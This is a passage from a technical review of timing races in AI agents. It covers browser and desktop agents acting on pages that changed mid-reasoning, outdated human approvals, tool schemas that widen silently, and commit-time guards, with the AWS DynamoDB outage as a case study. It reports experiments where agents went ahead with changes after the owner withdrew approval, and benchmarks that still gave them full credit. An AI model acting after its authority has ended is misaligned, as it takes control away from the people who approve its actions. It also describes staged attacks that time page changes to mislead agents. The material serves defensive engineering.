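The next countermeasure was an automatic detector. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked every ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then followed the agent's calls and halted the agent when it was about to complete a marked pair. The detector caught 25% of the exposed sequences among AgentDojo's correct solutions, but only 14% among the sequences the agent planned itself. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the misses to the tool descriptions, which leave out the user's request and the agent's plan.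 For example, reading a calendar and then sending an email is risky only if the email depends on what the calendar showed, which is clear only from the task.

Lilienthal and Hong's "tool fuser" replaces a risky pair of calls with one tool that does both, so the model no longer reasons between them. In the chat environment, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. If the checked state changed once a minute, the chance of a change landing in that gap would fall from 2.8% to 0.1%. The fused tool still makes the two calls one after the other, so it isn't strictly atomic, though Lilienthal and Hong call it that. Fusing also works only if ordinary code can decide what follows from the check. If the agent has to read an email and judge whether it amounts to consent, the model has to stay between the two calls.

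With all three countermeasures together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is far below the 85% reported for tasks (56 of 66) because the two figures measure different things. The 85% is the share of tasks where people judged that a change between two calls could spoil the result of a correct solution. The 12% describes runs that the agent actually carried out, and it probably counts only those the automatic detector flagged. The detector caught 14% of the agent's own exposed sequences. If there were 55 of those, it caught about eight, which is 12% of 66. On this reading, the 12% leaves out most exposed runs, and the improvement to 8% amounts to about three runs.

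Both figures measure exposure, not how often accidents happen. An exposed task still runs correctly whenever nobody changes the email or calendar between the two calls. To estimate harm, a reviewer has to combine the exposure with how often the data changes and how much damage the wrong action would do.

### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built DYNWEB, a benchmark that deliberately changes web pages while an agent is still reasoning. It has nine test pages, each with a simple instruction and one timed change. They ran ten popular open-source agents on these pages and on five real websites. The changes fall into three kinds. The agents' results depended on how they click: seven click at a position on the screen, as a person with a mouse does, and the other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) name an element of the page's underlying structure and have the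 browser activate it.

| What changes | Example from the test pages | Agents that click at a position | Agents that name an element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription window covers the link to an article | All failed | All resisted |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy below $600 | All failed | All failed |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | All failed | All failed |

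The change misled the agent in 125 of the 140 combinations of 14 cases and ten agents. The other 15 all paired a layout change with one of the three agents that refer to elements by name.

In a browser, an agent binds to the object by naming the element it wants to act on. If a link has moved, the click still reaches it, and if the link is gone, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. Reading the page's structure doesn't give this protection if the agent still clicks at positions. The agent Midscene works this way, and it failed every layout case. A reviewer can check whether a planned step identifies its target by name or by position. The same check applies outside browsers. If somebody may insert a row, "delete row 7" could remove the wrong order, while "delete the order with number 7" would still identify the right one.

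Binding did not protect against changed data or expired one-time passwords, because in both cases the agent acted on the right element. An agent that takes longer to reason than the password lasts will fail, request a new one and fail again, perhaps without end, unless a later attempt is faster.

DYNWEB schedules each change to fall between an agent's check and its action, so the results show what agents do when a relevant change occurs, but not how often such changes occur. The results also don't cover what happens after the first wrong action, so a misdirected click scores the same whether it opens a useless page or confirms a purchase.

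### Looking again just before the action

Jiang and colleagues tested a defence they call pre-execution validation. While the model reasons, two standard browser features record every relevant change to the page's structure, text and element sizes. Immediately before the action, a validator reads this record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the validator cancels it and alerts the user.

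Jiang and colleagues added the validator to one of the seven position-clicking agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The page change misled the agent in every case without the validator and in none with it. The validator added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and reduced the gap from around 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds, the time between reading the record and performing the click. The browser has no way to combine the reading and the click into one step, so this short gap remains. To test how much it matters, they ran 1,000 trials of each of two schemes that tried to place a change inside it. The schemes succeeded two and three times.

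The drop from 100% to 0% is only weak evidence that the validator is useful. Jiang and colleagues counted whether the change misled the agent, and a validator that cancelled every action would also score 0%. They acknowledge that many websites change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and that these changes can trigger the validator and interrupt the agent's work.

Xu built a similar defence for the desktop, where an agent moves between programs and cannot rely on browser features. Before each click, the defence takes a new screenshot, compares the area around the click and the rest of the screen with the earlier screenshot, and looks for new windows. This takes less than 0.1 seconds. The defence stopped every wrong click in 180 staged trials in which something visible changed, and it raised no false alarms in 30 undisturbed trials. In 45 trials in which the page changed invisibly,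 it stopped practically none. The result was the same with two other models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus, because comparing screenshots can only detect visible changes.

The same blind spot can occur without an attack. If a colleague cancels an appointment in the clinic's database and the agent's booking page doesn't refresh, the two screenshots match and the defence allows the click. A check should therefore query the system that stores the fact the action depends on, which here is the clinic's database.

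Thirty undisturbed trials on a quiet desktop are also an easy test for false alarms. Su and colleagues re-implemented the desktop defence and ran it on 49 web tasks whose pages change by themselves, such as dashboards and games. With the larger of two models, the agent solved 39.5% of the tasks without the defence and 33.3% with it. They attribute the loss to the defence, which cannot tell a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the measured loss could be noise. The difference is only about three tasks, and the agent also solved 33.3% when they re-implemented it without any defence in their own software. A better check would look only at the facts that govern the action, as Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) do in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, which the next section discusses.

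### Ordinary websites and ordinary work

Researchers staged almost all of the changes that produced these results, many of them as attacks. A sceptic can fairly object that such changes pose little risk to a company whose agents visit reputable sites and internal systems.

But ordinary sites produce the same changes without anybody's intending harm. Jiang and colleagues begin with the homepage of the magazine *Forbes*, where an advertisement loads after the article links and partly covers one of them, so that a click meant for the article can open the advertiser's page. Their five real test sites behaved like the staged ones. The rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon misled the same seven agents as the staged layout changes. All ten agents failed on live prices at Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and in a Google Sheets document that several people were editing at once. (The section on parallel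 agents returns to that last situation, with subagents in place of the people.)

These five cases are weaker evidence than their tick marks suggest. Jiang and colleagues chose the sites because they change often. The price tasks ask the agent for the current price of a share or of Bitcoin, and count an answer a few seconds old as a failure. A person reading the page aloud would often fail the same test without anyone minding. The cases show that normal websites can trigger the fault, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

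Su and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 100 OSWorld tasks, with nobody interfering, and counted 17.4% of its steps as stale. With a smaller model the figure was 17.2%. They measured staleness from changes on the screen, which is a proxy for whether the action had become wrong, and their results suggest that many of these steps did no harm. They also tested NightWatch, a small model that watches the screen while the agent's large model reasons. It can interrupt the reasoning, cancel a pending action or signal that the screen has settled. NightWatch reduced stale steps from 17.4% to 8.3%, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs. It cancelled only 0.03 actions per task. Most of the improvement on these tasks came from better timing of the next screenshot, so much of the staleness probably arose because the agent took a screenshot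 while its last action was still taking effect.

Cancelling mattered much more on the 49 changing web tasks. When Su and colleagues switched off only NightWatch's power to cancel actions, the share of actions whose target had changed before they took effect rose from 3.6% to 15.9%, and the agent's success rate fell from 44.2% to 36.1%. These tasks also involved no attacker. The two sets of tasks suggest that stale steps are common in ordinary work, and that they do little harm on a quiet desktop but considerable harm on live pages. The rate λ is a good place for a reviewer to start when judging which setting a plan resembles.

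### Why reminding the agent does not help

Several tests have found little benefit from simply instructing an agent to check again before acting. In Lilienthal and Hong's study, 53 of 55 exposed plans remained exposed after the request was rewritten. In DYNWEB, adding a warning about page updates to the agent's standing instructions made no measurable difference.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) compares reminding an agent to check for changes with showing it the changed information. In its clinic-booking environment, a value changes after the agent has seen it and before the agent acts on it. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 tasks correctly without help, two with a reminder to check the source again, and 15 when the environment showed it the updated value. The sample is small, and every task contains a change by design, so the score of zero doesn't mean that the model fails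 at booking in general. Kadu and colleagues report that the difference between 2 and 15 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The model could evidently use the new value, so the weakness was in checking for it. Adding the sentence "re-check before acting" therefore hardly improves a plan under review. The plan needs a mechanism that reads the value again and either shows it to the model or blocks the action. Both kinds of update in *CoAgent*, the triggered fresh read and the pushed message, would qualify.

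### What to do when the check fails

When a check finds a change, the agent can rerun the model on the new state, but this starts another gap as long as the first. If each attempt passes the check with probability exp(−λΔ), the agent needs exp(λΔ) attempts on average. With a gap of 6.51 seconds, the average is 1.1 attempts at one change a minute, 1.9 at one change every ten seconds and 8.8 at one every three seconds.

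*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) uses small tasks in which the screen changes while the agent reasons, with no attacker involved. In one task the agent has to click a balloon. The model Qwen3.8-27B hit it every time when the balloon stayed in place until the click, and never when it moved at 8 pixels a second, although every click arrived before the deadline. The model had correctly located the balloon in the screenshot, but the balloon had moved by the time of the click. The paper then compares keeping the action, restarting the model on a newer screenshot, and keeping the decision while updating only the click position or the code to type.

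| Change on the screen | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel a second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels a second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels a second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Login code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials. Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, restarting did harm, because the original click would have hit and the restart delayed it until the balloon had moved away. Updating took about a thousandth of a second, while restarting added as much as 6 seconds.

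These are laboratory tasks, and Chen and Wang wrote a special update rule for each. The rules also assume that the decision still holds. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reverses while the agent reasons, so the right action becomes the opposite trade. Updating a position or a number can't correct that. The agent has to decide again, which leaves another gap before it acts.

For such steps, an agent can still use the second Unix cure and have the system that carries out the action check the condition. Someone who wants to buy a share for at most $600 can place a limit order, and the exchange checks the price at the moment of the trade. An agent can do the same wherever a service accepts a condition with the request. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent submit a click with a description of the page it expects, and reject the click if the page no longer matches.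 Current browsers don't do this, so an agent that buys through an ordinary web form still has to rely on a check made slightly before the click, and the page can change in between.

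## Approvals that go out of date

In the last section, the agent did its own checking, and the gaps between check and use lasted seconds. A person's approval of a plan is also a check, and agents rely on it when each step takes effect. In the orders migration, a person approves the plan at 10:00, and subagent B might drop the *address* column at 10:35, when the approval is 35 minutes old.

Many approvals have to last a long time. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, explains how to save a run that is waiting for approval and resume it later. *Human in the loop*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives "months or years" as the typical wait for one type of approval.

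An approval can be out of date when it is given, because the agent reads the facts, writes its request and then waits for an answer. Someone who says yes on Monday morning may be approving an action based on Friday's data. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) therefore counts an approval's age from when the agent read the facts. By the formula in the last section, if a relevant change happens once a day on average and a request waits eight hours, there is a 28% chance that the facts have changed.

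Three things can change during the wait. Another team may start a report at 10:15 that reads *address*, which makes the plan's summary false. The lead agent may rewrite step B2, or the supplier of a tool that B2 calls may release a new version, so what runs is no longer what the approver saw. Or the approver may call a halt, and subagent B then acts without permission even though the plan and the data haven't changed. A reviewer has to check for each change separately, because a check for one can miss the others.

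### When the world changes

Shraga and colleagues studied systems that adjust themselves while they run, such as a network of sensors that changes its radio settings to avoid interference. A controller proposes an adjustment, a language model approves or rejects it, and the system applies it a little later. They simulated five such systems and tested whether adjustments that were acceptable when checked were still acceptable eight steps later. Depending on the system, 3.4% to 24.7% of the approvals had become wrong, even with no attacker involved. A fixed rule replaced the language model in this experiment, so the figures exclude the model's own mistakes.

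Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime, up to a fixed maximum:

steps until expiry = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose the network is allowed to lose up to 10% of its messages. If it is losing 6%, and that rate has recently changed by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. If it is losing 9.5%, the approval expires before the next step, and the system uses a fallback action instead. With this rule, at most 1.8% of the approvals that passed were wrong when used in any of the five systems. In the sensor network, the only system with a performance comparison, the rule did not lower performance. A single deadline for all approvals lowered the average score there from −960 to −1,200.

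The rule assumes that the near future resembles the recent past, so it can fail when a value jumps suddenly. It also works only for a number with a limit. The statement that only one program uses *address* is either true or false, and it can become false with no gradual change beforehand if another team's report starts using *address*. Any expiry time for such a fact is a guess, so the system has to check the fact again before it acts.

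### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

In October 2025 an out-of-date check helped take down DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), for nearly three hours in one US region. The software was conventional automation, not AI, but it had several independent actors, a written plan and a check that was used long after it was made.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should stand behind each name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. The outage developed as follows:

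1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked once that it was newer than the plan last applied, and began to update the names one by one.
2. This Enactor met unusually long delays and had to retry several names.
3. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans.
4. A faster Enactor picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every name.
5. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
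6. At about the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional name and wrote its old plan over the newer one. Its newness check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
7. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the regional name with no addresses at all.
8. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a later plan and engineers had to repair it by hand.

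The failures began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19. Engineers restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but other AWS services that depended on DynamoDB took until the following afternoon to recover.

The table maps these moments to the guide words.

| Moment | Guide word and reference point | Would a review of one Enactor's steps raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| The slow Enactor checks that its plan is newer | EARLY, relative to the writes that rely on the check | Only if the team examines checking steps |
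| Retries delay the slow Enactor | TOO LONG, for the update as a whole | Almost certainly |
| The Planner writes newer plans and the fast Enactor applies one | None, since both work as intended | No |
| The slow Enactor writes its old plan | LATE, relative to its own check; AFTER, relative to the fast Enactor's write | LATE perhaps; AFTER only if the team considers a second Enactor |
| The clean-up deletes the old plan | EARLY, relative to the slow Enactor's finish | Only if the team asks who else may be using the plan |
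| No Enactor can apply a later plan | NO, since the intended update does not happen | Perhaps, but without this cause |

The damage came from the slow Enactor finishing its work. The guide word most likely to come up is TOO LONG, and the answer would probably have been reassuring, because two other Enactors do the same job and the names get their new addresses even if one Enactor is slow.

As with the customer's lost correction in the migration, each pair of events looks tolerable on its own. If an old plan overwrites a newer one, customers get an outdated list of machines until the next update. If the clean-up deletes an old plan that no name uses, customers are not affected. The record ended up empty only because the slow Enactor wrote after the fast one and before the deletion.

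AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning them on again, but didn't describe the fix. Either of two checks would have prevented the failure. The Enactors already replaced each name's plan in one indivisible operation, which could also have required the new plan to be newer than the one in place. Alternatively, the clean-up could have skipped any plan in use. A condition tested in the same operation that makes the change is called a *commit-time guard*.

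### When the plan or the tool changes

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a formal list of the inputs it accepts. After a user approves a tool, the agent may call it for weeks while the supplier releases new versions.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compares successive versions of tools across 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers. One tool that ran commands originally took a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose which program would interpret the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was compatible by the usual standard. But a rule an approver had written with one interpreter in mind no longer limited what the agent could run.

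Ameur and colleagues found 580 tool changes that kept all old calls valid. Of these, 412 let the tool accept something new, and at least 76 added or widened an input that controls what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. A few servers account for most of the serious cases, so the study shows that such changes happen but not how common they are. They also surveyed eight programs that connect agents to MCP tools or scan the tools for risks. They saw none ask for a new approval when a tool's inputs widened, though they could not tell for two.

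Asking for approval again after every change would be safer but would interrupt people often. Ameur and colleagues counted the requests that different rules would cause for the tools that existed in both releases.

| Ask for a new approval when | Requests |
|---|---|
| The description or the inputs change in any way | 2,004 |
| The inputs change in any way | 1,197 |
| The tool might accept something it did not accept before | 645 |
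| An old call would stop working | 617 |

The last two rules interrupt people about equally often, but over different changes. The rule about old calls misses all 412 widenings.

Comparing definitions cannot catch a tool whose behavior changes while its definition stays the same. When tests for *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers some weeks later, seven tools gave different results, although each server's recorded version number had not changed. The meaning of a call can also depend on a default. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a request to create a GitHub repository that specified only the repository's name. One version of GitHub's server made the repository public, and the next made it private. If an operator rolls the server back while a call is waiting, a repository that the approver expected to be private could therefore become public.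 Requests that explicitly asked for a private repository worked the same way in both versions, so a reviewer should ask the agent to state every input that matters instead of relying on defaults.

The agent's instructions can also change while it waits for approval. OpenAI recommends that developers who expect long waits store their code's version number with each saved run and resume the run with the matching version.

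### When the authority ends

An approval can also end while the plan, the tool and the data stay the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release and then loses its approval. The release files are unchanged, so a version check passes, and the software goes out against the owner's wishes.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products, all for faults the vendors have since fixed. In five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy tightened. The other twelve were not timing faults, because nothing had changed since the approval and the product did something the approval did not cover. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common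 either type is.

A separate experiment tested whether agents notice that their authority has ended. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table gives the number of tasks in which the agent went ahead without authority.

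| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The three strongest models followed the notice almost every time, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. A notice can also come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the model had already sent the change together with the preparatory call.

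Benchmark scores can hide these failures. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the customer's permission just before the first change. Four of the five models still completed the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full credit because it checked only the final database.

His remedy, *commit-time authorization*, has the service that applies the change make the last check. The check and the change happen in one indivisible operation, which succeeds only if the approval is valid and matches the exact action, the facts still hold, the prerequisites are finished, and nobody has cancelled the task.

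The same approval has to be both still valid and for the current version. Suppose a manager approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and a colleague approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. If a program checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether anyone approved version 8, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

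### Expiry times for delegated authority

The approval and the data are often in different systems, so no single operation can check both. Zheng and colleagues tested a setup that requested authorization from one system and then wrote to another. When they withdrew the permission between the two steps, the write still went through.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a short-lived, single-use pass that the approval system issues for one exact action. The data system uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the change. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires.

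A shorter lifetime reduces that risk but makes more actions fail. In cloud tests with 16 workers changing separate records, about 96% of actions finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds and all of them within one second. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one in 16 succeeded, whatever the lifetime, because the first write moved the record to a new version and the other reservations were for the old one.

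Expiry can also cause damage by itself. The AWS system that manages physical servers holds a lease on each one, a time-limited claim that it has to renew. While DynamoDB was down, the leases ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to renew that new ones timed out before it could finish. The system made no progress until engineers slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of it.

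Agents usually hold delegated authority as a token, a digital pass with an expiry time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can remain valid after the task is over or expire in the middle of it. A call that is right as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. But if a system asks for approval too often, tired users grant broad permissions to stop the requests. OpenAI's toolkit offers such a permission. A decision to always approve a tool lasts for the rest of the run, even if the developer saves the run and resumes it much later.

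An agent's general permission and its approval for a specific action need separate checks. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000. If somebody withdraws the approval for one order, the agent still has its general permission, and a system that checks only that permission will let the order through.

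### Which changes should void an approval?

If every change voided every approval, the orders migration could never finish, since a customer may place an order at any moment. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that make an action wrong from changes that only make its data newer. In the paper's example, an agent with a £100 limit is waiting for approval to refund £80 for a defective item.

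| Change during the wait | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The customer changes their display name | Refund, with the new name |
| The agent's limit falls to £90 | Refund |
| The shop corrects its records, and the item is not defective | Plan again |
| The agent's limit falls to £50 | Stop |
| Another worker pays the refund | Stop |

Each of these changes gives some record a new version number, so a guard that checks only versions would stop the refund in all five cases. Lyu and colleagues built a program that records the conditions behind an action and rechecks those that a change affects. It gave the expected answer in all 15 of their test cases, while a rule that replanned after any change replanned needlessly in every harmless case. They wrote the conditions and expected answers themselves, and the tests involved no language model. The result depends on somebody listing the right conditions.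 When Lyu and colleagues randomly removed the link to the decisive condition in 10% of the dangerous runs, the program let about 10% of the dangerous actions through.

Zheng and colleagues tested the same choice with proposals from language models and a real database. Their test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations in job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access control. They include restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting a role. Each operation has a list of conditions under which it is safe. After the agent has read the data, and before its write takes effect, a script makes a change. Some changes break one of the conditions, and others are harmless counterparts that leave them all true. ShiftGuard then runs the same proposed action through different commit-time guards:

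- The *epoch guard* blocks the action if anything in the system has changed.
- The *version guard* blocks it if the record that the agent read has changed.
- The *predicate guard* blocks it if one of the listed conditions no longer holds.

For example, an agent may want to promote a snapshot of some data to official use after the snapshot has passed validation.

| Change before the write | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
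|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails a new validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit field on the snapshot's record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes a note in a separate monitoring table | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

None of the three guards allowed a harmful write when the listed conditions covered the change. Without a guard, 45.5% of the scripted writes did harm, though that rate depends on how many harmful changes the researchers staged. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the epoch guard blocked the action every time, the version guard blocked it 80% of the time, and the predicate guard never blocked it.

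The 80% figure comes from the design of the test. The version guard blocks whenever the record changes, and four out of five harmless changes touched the record. The guard would block far less often in a system where most updates concern other records. A reviewer can estimate the figure for a particular plan by checking who else writes to the record and how many of those writes matter.

Zheng and colleagues also tried an ordinary check as a separate operation immediately before the write. It failed as often as no check when the script placed a change exactly between the check and the write, but let through at most 0.2% harmful writes when changes came at random times. Page-level validation in browsers has the same weakness.

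### Hazards that nobody listed

The predicate guard did best because the researchers had listed the conditions that the test then broke. They also staged five hazards that were not on the lists, and the guard let through all five in every trial:

| Hazard | Epoch and version guards |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes a file after another job has started to refer to it | Allowed |
| It adds workers to a job after others have used up the quota | Allowed |
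| It promotes a snapshot after someone has promoted a newer one | Blocked |
| It changes a compromised credential while another change is in progress | Blocked |
| It grants a role after the approval for it has expired | Blocked |

In three of the five cases, the epoch and version guards stopped the write because the script had changed the record the agent was about to write. They missed the new reference and the exhausted quota, which were in other tables that neither guard checked.

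The expired approval was easier to catch in the test than it would often be in practice, because the script wrote "approval expired" into the record, which changed its version. A real approval may reach its expiry time without any change to the record. A guard that only compares versions won't detect this, so the condition has to compare the expiry time with the current time.

A predicate guard misses any change that its author forgot to write a condition for. A version guard catches some changes that nobody thought of, but it also stops for changes that do not matter. A predicate guard is usually enough for an action that the agent can easily repeat or undo. For an irreversible action, such as dropping a column, a reviewer can require both guards and send the plan back to a person when the version has changed, even if every listed condition still holds. Zheng and colleagues did not test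 this combination.

### Where the version number comes from

A version guard needs the number of the version the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of supplying it. In one, the software running the agent recorded the number when the agent read the data, and in the other, the model wrote it into its request.

Harmful writes got through in 4.9% of the 3,456 proposals from the three main models when the model supplied the version number, but none got through when the software supplied it. For example, an agent might read a snapshot at version 17 but mistakenly write 18 in its request. If another program then records a failed validation, the snapshot moves to version 18, and the guard allows the promotion because the numbers match.

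The rate depended on how accurately a model copied. Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its proposals led to harmful writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied almost perfectly and had rates of 1.1% or lower. Zheng and colleagues used mostly small, compressed open models, so the 4.9% rate may not apply to stronger ones. The remedy adds almost no overhead, and a reviewer can require it for any model.

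When a guard blocks an action, the content of its message affects whether the agent tries again. Models retried the harmful action in 48.2% of cases when the message mentioned only a new version and offered possibly outdated data, but in 1.6% when it named the failed condition and gave the current value. A guard should stop the second attempt too, but a clear message makes the agent more likely to do something useful instead.

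All of these races were scripted, so the experiments compare guards fairly on the same events but don't measure how often such events happen to agents in real use.

### Taking up an old plan

An agent that resumes a plan after a long wait, or inherits one from another agent, can act on outdated assumptions even after refreshing its data. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that prepares a shipment for an order the customer then cancels. A second agent loads the latest plan and the latest state of the order, but still ships the goods because the plan is based on the order as it stood before the cancellation.

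The PlanFence system saves each plan with the exact versions of the facts it relies on. Before an important action, it compares those versions with the current ones in the systems that own the facts. If they differ, the agent may replan once. If the facts have changed again after that, PlanFence blocks the action.

Chen and colleagues ran 30 workflows of five agents each, with one change after planning. With PlanFence, all 30 finished correctly. Agents that only refreshed their data acted on the old plan in all 30, but this comparison is harsh because they refreshed only after writing the action. In a further test, the agents refreshed before writing the action and adapted it in 28 of the 30 workflows. None of these workflows finished correctly, because a later agent that audited the result still had the old data and undid the work. Every agent that can reverse an action, including an auditor,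 therefore needs the new data.

Replanning fails when facts change faster than the agent can plan. When there were two relevant changes per second and replanning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 runs. There is also a short gap between PlanFence's check and the action, and in one live run a fact changed during that gap.

### An approval with its conditions attached

Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval carry a "freshness contract" that records what the approver checked, when the facts were observed, what ends the approval, and what happens then. The contract for step B4 of the migration could look like this.

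| Part of the contract | Step B4 |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Drop the column *address* from the orders table |
| Facts it depends on | The street and city in every row match *address*; no running program uses *address* |
| Time of the observations | 10:31 for the rows, 10:00 for the programs |
| What ends the approval | Either fact becomes false, the approver calls a halt, or the database engineer goes off duty at noon |
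| What happens then | Keep the column and ask again |

The database can test the rows in the same operation that drops the column, but it cannot test whether another program uses *address*, because that information is in the cluster's configuration and in other teams' code. The plan needs a different safeguard for this, such as requiring the old application to shut down first, and somebody still has to ask the other teams. The fallback of keeping the column limits the harm from a mistake, since an unused column takes up only some disk space for another week, while dropping one that a program still needs can permanently lose data.

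## Tool calls that start, return and finish at different times

The old application has to shut down before anyone drops the column *address*. Subagent C requests the shutdown in step C4 of the migration. The cluster replies almost at once, but each running copy of the old application first finishes its customers' open orders, so "after C4" can mean five different moments. The times in the table are invented.

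| Moment | What happens in C4 | Time | If B4 drops *address* at this moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | Subagent C sends the request | 10:34:00 | The cluster may not have received the request yet |
| Accepted | The cluster records that the old application should stop | 10:34:01 | Open orders fail, because the old application still writes *address* |
| Returned | Subagent C gets the reply | 10:34:02 | Open orders fail, because the reply confirms only the acceptance |
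| Taken effect | The last copy of the old application stops | 10:34:40 | No open order fails, but subagent B has no way to know this yet |
| Visible to others | The cluster's status shows no running copies | 10:34:50 | No open order fails, and subagent B can check this first |

In an asynchronous call, these moments can be far apart, and if the connection breaks, the call may take effect even though the reply never arrives. An effect can also be visible before it is complete. For example, C1 finds the two columns while B2 is still filling them.

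The rule that X comes before Y only if end(X) ≤ start(Y) therefore works only if end(X) is the time when the effect Y needs is in place. For C4 and B4, that time is 10:34:40, and subagent B has to wait another ten seconds to confirm that the effect is in place.

### What the agent receives while a job runs

*Agentao* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, points out that some model interfaces require a result for every tool call. But a job that takes 20 minutes has no result to return immediately. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that the software running the agent return an interim response with a job ID, then send a separate message with the same ID when the job ends. Alternatively, one tool can submit the job and another can look up its status, as in steps A2 and A3 of the migration, but the agent then has to make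 extra calls and decide when to check.

The Model Context Protocol added a similar feature in November 2025, which is still experimental. According to *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), a tool can return a handle immediately and deliver its result later, which avoids holding open a long call that the agent's side might cut off. In *Flama* (2026), a toolkit for building such services, a job's status is "running" until it becomes "completed" or "failed".

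Each of these designs returns an acceptance where the agent normally finds a result. If the agent treats "job 17 started" as a result, subagent A may skip A3 and write "backup done" in the plan file a second after A2. The guide word is EARLY because the entry comes before an earlier call has completed.

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this mistake. Each of its 712 test cases gives the agent two or three unrelated tasks at once. Each task needs a series of calls in a fixed order, and the results come back late. A good agent works on another task while it waits for a result, but doesn't continue the first task until that result arrives. The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed 38% of the cases. Shi and colleagues report that performance fell most clearly when models continued a task before the result it needed had arrived.

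The 38% overstates the problem, because a case counts as a success only if every task in it succeeds. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks. If its failures were independent, it would complete about 45% of two-task cases and 30% of three-task cases. The 38% lies between those figures. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### A timeout, a retry and a second payment

Suppose the backup job starts, but the reply to A2 gets lost. Subagent A waits 30 seconds, assumes the call failed and starts the copy again. Two copies now run, although A1 checked that the disk had room for one. The reply was LATE relative to the agent's waiting time. The second copy is what Pumfrey calls a commission, an effect nobody required.

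The same fault does more harm when money is involved. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier £300 for invoice 1047. It sends the request to a payment service and gets no reply for 30 seconds. What it should do next depends on which of three things happened to the request, and it can't tell which. The table shows how much the supplier receives in each case.

| What happened to the first request | Give up | Retry | Look for the payment, then retry if there is none | Retry with an idempotency key |
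|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | £0 | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| The service paid, but the reply got lost | £300 | £600 | £300 | £300 |
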